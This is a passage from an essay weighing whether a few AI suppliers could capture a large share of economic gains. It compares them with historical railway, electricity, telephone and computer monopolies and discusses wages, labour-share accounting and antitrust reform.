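Economists at New York University blame policy instead. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* summarises their argument that Europe has the same technology but hasn't seen the same rise in concentration. They point to high entry costs, weaker competition policy and business lobbying in the United States. Autor and colleagues reply that they find similar patterns in other rich countries, and that the industries that concentrated most also had faster productivity growth,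 which is hard to explain if their leading firms were protected from competition.

The longer record supports Autor and colleagues on this point. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) puts the largest 1% of firms' share of sales at about 73% in Germany and 87% in Switzerland by 2020, and both shares have risen for decades. But these are shares of whole economies, and the New York economists studied recent decades, so weak competition policy could still have added to the American rise since the 1980s.

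### What the suppliers kept

AI suppliers have more in common with railway, electricity, telephone and computer companies than with farms or cotton mills. The table gives approximate figures for how large and dominant those companies became.

| Supplier | Dominance | Largest annual sales, relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US railways, whole industry | Seven groups controlled about two thirds of the track in 1906 | 7% |
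| US electricity, whole industry | Eight holding companies controlled about 73% of the private industry in 1932 | Nearly 4% |
| AT&T | 79% of telephones in the early 1930s | 2% |
| IBM | About 70% of computers in the 1960s | 1% |
| Alphabet | About 90% of internet searches | 1% |

Sales overstate these companies' share of the economy, and the figures for IBM and Alphabet include sales abroad. Even so, none of the three individual companies got much above 2%. The whole railway industry, with hundreds of companies, reached less than a third of the 24% that four AI firms would hold if AI became 30% of the economy and they owned every layer of the AI industry.

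Railways kept less of the gains than their power suggests because they built too many competing lines. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from nearly 2 cents in the late 1860s to about 0.7 cents in 1900, partly because prices fell generally. The crash of 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred railways (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*). After another crash in 1893, the banker J. P. Morgan and others merged failed lines into larger systems. Wheeler fears AI will follow this pattern. Competition did not protect towns with only one line, and railways gave secret discounts to favoured customers such as Standard Oil. Lorries and cars eventually ended the railways' dominance.

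Electricity suppliers remained local monopolies because it made no sense to run two sets of wires down a street. State commissions began setting their prices in 1907, and a 1935 federal law broke up most of the holding companies. Utilities never took over the factories they powered. Americans now spend less than 2% of GDP on electricity, although almost every business would stop without it. AI could also become essential to business while accounting for a small share of spending, if competition or regulators kept its price down.

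AT&T was a monopoly until its original patents expired in 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market, and AT&T's share of telephones fell to about half in the early 1900s. It recovered by buying many of these companies, and stayed dominant until an antitrust case led to its break-up in 1984. The new companies therefore weakened AT&T's dominance only while they stayed independent. Cursor was also independent until SpaceX bought it.

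New uses of computers weakened IBM's dominance more than the courts did. The US government brought an antitrust case against IBM in 1969 and dropped it in 1982. By then IBM had launched a personal computer that ran on Intel's processor and Microsoft's software, and those two companies went on to collect most of the profits from PCs. Microsoft later fell behind in internet search and smartphones, though it remains one of the world's most valuable companies. Investors in the internet's fibre networks did worse, and *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) argues that an AI crash could resemble the fibre crash.

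The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If AI raised a $30 trillion economy to $40 trillion and its suppliers kept 2.2% of the increase, they would receive $220 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the larger economy. But Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes many products that were easy to copy. If a few AI suppliers kept a third of the increase, they would receive about 8% of the larger economy.

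### Wages, the labour share and reform

British workers waited a long time to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, so most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Other historians date the rise in wages earlier. Some workers, such as handloom weavers, never caught up. Their pay fell by more than half in the decades after 1805, and the next generation found work in other trades.

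Imas told Patel that Ricardo correctly expected machines to take over the valuable jobs of his time, but did not foresee that people would spend their savings on new things, which would create other jobs. In 2026, the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was the highest since 2000.

Economists agree much less about recent decades. Workers have received roughly 60% of national income for most of the period since the Industrial Revolution, and most measures show that share falling in the United States since about 2000. However, Imas cites work by the economist Andrew Atkeson that finds no fall when the accounting rules are held constant.

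Counting software as an investment lowers the measured labour share. Suppose a company sells $100 of services, buys nothing from other firms and pays $60 in wages, of which $10 goes to programmers who write its own software. Its value added is $100 and its labour share is 60%. If statisticians count the software as an investment, its value added becomes $110 and its labour share falls to about 55%, although nobody's pay has changed. US statisticians began counting software this way in 1999 and research spending in 2013. They revised earlier years too, so the measured labour share falls as companies invest more in software and research.

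Autor and colleagues answer that a change in accounting rules can't explain why payroll has fallen relative to sales. This answer works well for manufacturing, where payroll as a share of sales fell by about 5.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, but less well elsewhere. In their data, payroll barely changed relative to sales in retail and rose in wholesale trade and finance. The fall in manufacturing is therefore fairly certain, but the size of the fall across the whole economy depends on how one treats software, research, housing and the self-employed.

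Voters and politicians also affected who gained, though slowly. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required US railways to charge reasonable rates and created a commission to enforce this, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates. Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates in 1906. In 1904 the Court also broke up Northern Securities, a holding company that had combined two competing railways across the northern United States.

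The 1906 law also barred railways from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves, because some owned coal mines and could charge rival mines more for transport. This rule was an early version of Besanson's proposal that AI suppliers treat competing applications no worse than their own. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1909 that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only held shares. An AI supplier could use a similar loophole if a law covered only the applications it ran directly.

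In 1907 Congress banned companies from giving money to candidates in federal elections. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman (2026) warns that the power of today's largest AI companies could bring back the corrupt politics that led to such laws. The historian Gabriel Kolko was more skeptical of the period's reforms, arguing that many railway executives had wanted regulation because it would end their price wars.

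### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Carvalho thinks earlier automation may be a poor guide to AI. The machines of the Industrial Revolution took over physical tasks that people aren't especially good at, so workers could move up a "cognitive ladder" to jobs that depended on intelligence. AI competes for those jobs too, and there may be no jobs further up. It is also useful for far more tasks than any earlier machine. Competition with AI could discourage people from learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace.

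Past automation replaced skilled mental work as well as physical work. Machines took over from telephone operators and from clerks who did calculations. But each machine did one kind of task, so women who would have become operators could become typists instead. A general-purpose AI could learn both jobs at once. People would then have to look for work that needs a body or that customers want a person to do. Some of those jobs would be good, but for most accountants they would be no better than the ones they lost.

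If Carvalho is right, the experience of the young women who came after the operators doesn't show that future generations will find equally good jobs. His argument would do less to weaken the evidence on spending. Farming shrank as a share of the economy because people wanted only so much food, whatever kind of work the machines replaced. If AI suppliers competed on price, their share of the economy could still fall, even if most office workers had lost their jobs.

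Dominant suppliers of earlier technologies have lost their lead, but that history may be less reassuring for AI. IBM lost its lead partly because the personal computer needed different products and customers. An AI supplier can adapt the model it already has, so new uses may strengthen the leader. Electricity is the best counterexample to the worry that AI suppliers will enter other industries, because it was just as general and its suppliers stayed out of their customers' businesses. But a power company learns almost nothing about how its customers work, whereas an AI supplier could learn a great deal.

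Carvalho adds that AI companies can sell to the whole world from a few places, and that governments will treat them as part of national security. Most countries have little power over a foreign AI supplier, whereas American regulators could regulate every mile of American track. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 for the war and handed them back in March 1920. Carvalho thinks a government might never hand back control of AI, because its military uses don't end with a war.

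Trammell points out that no product's entire supply chain has yet been automated, which is a deeper problem for the comparison. A tractor replaces farm workers, but people still mine the ore, build the engine and repair the machine. Their wages limit how cheap the tractor can become. If half of a $50,000 tractor's price pays for labour somewhere along the chain, even free machines and materials would lower the price only to $25,000. These wages also return some of the money spent on machines to workers.

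If machines did all the work, from mining to repair, both effects would disappear. No earlier case shows what would then happen to wages. Cotton and farming don't show whether people would tire of automated goods and turn to services provided by people, because in both cases people had other new things to buy and workers had other jobs to do.

History is therefore a better guide to the years before full automation than to those after it. AT&T's experience suggests that those earlier years could be long, because companies have to reorganise around a new machine before it becomes profitable. AI could shorten this period if it can learn to work with a company's existing systems, which a mechanical switch could not do. Faster adoption would leave lawmakers less time to respond. Congress took 19 years after its first railway law to pass one that let regulators set rates, while AI suppliers' revenue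 has recently been roughly tripling every year.
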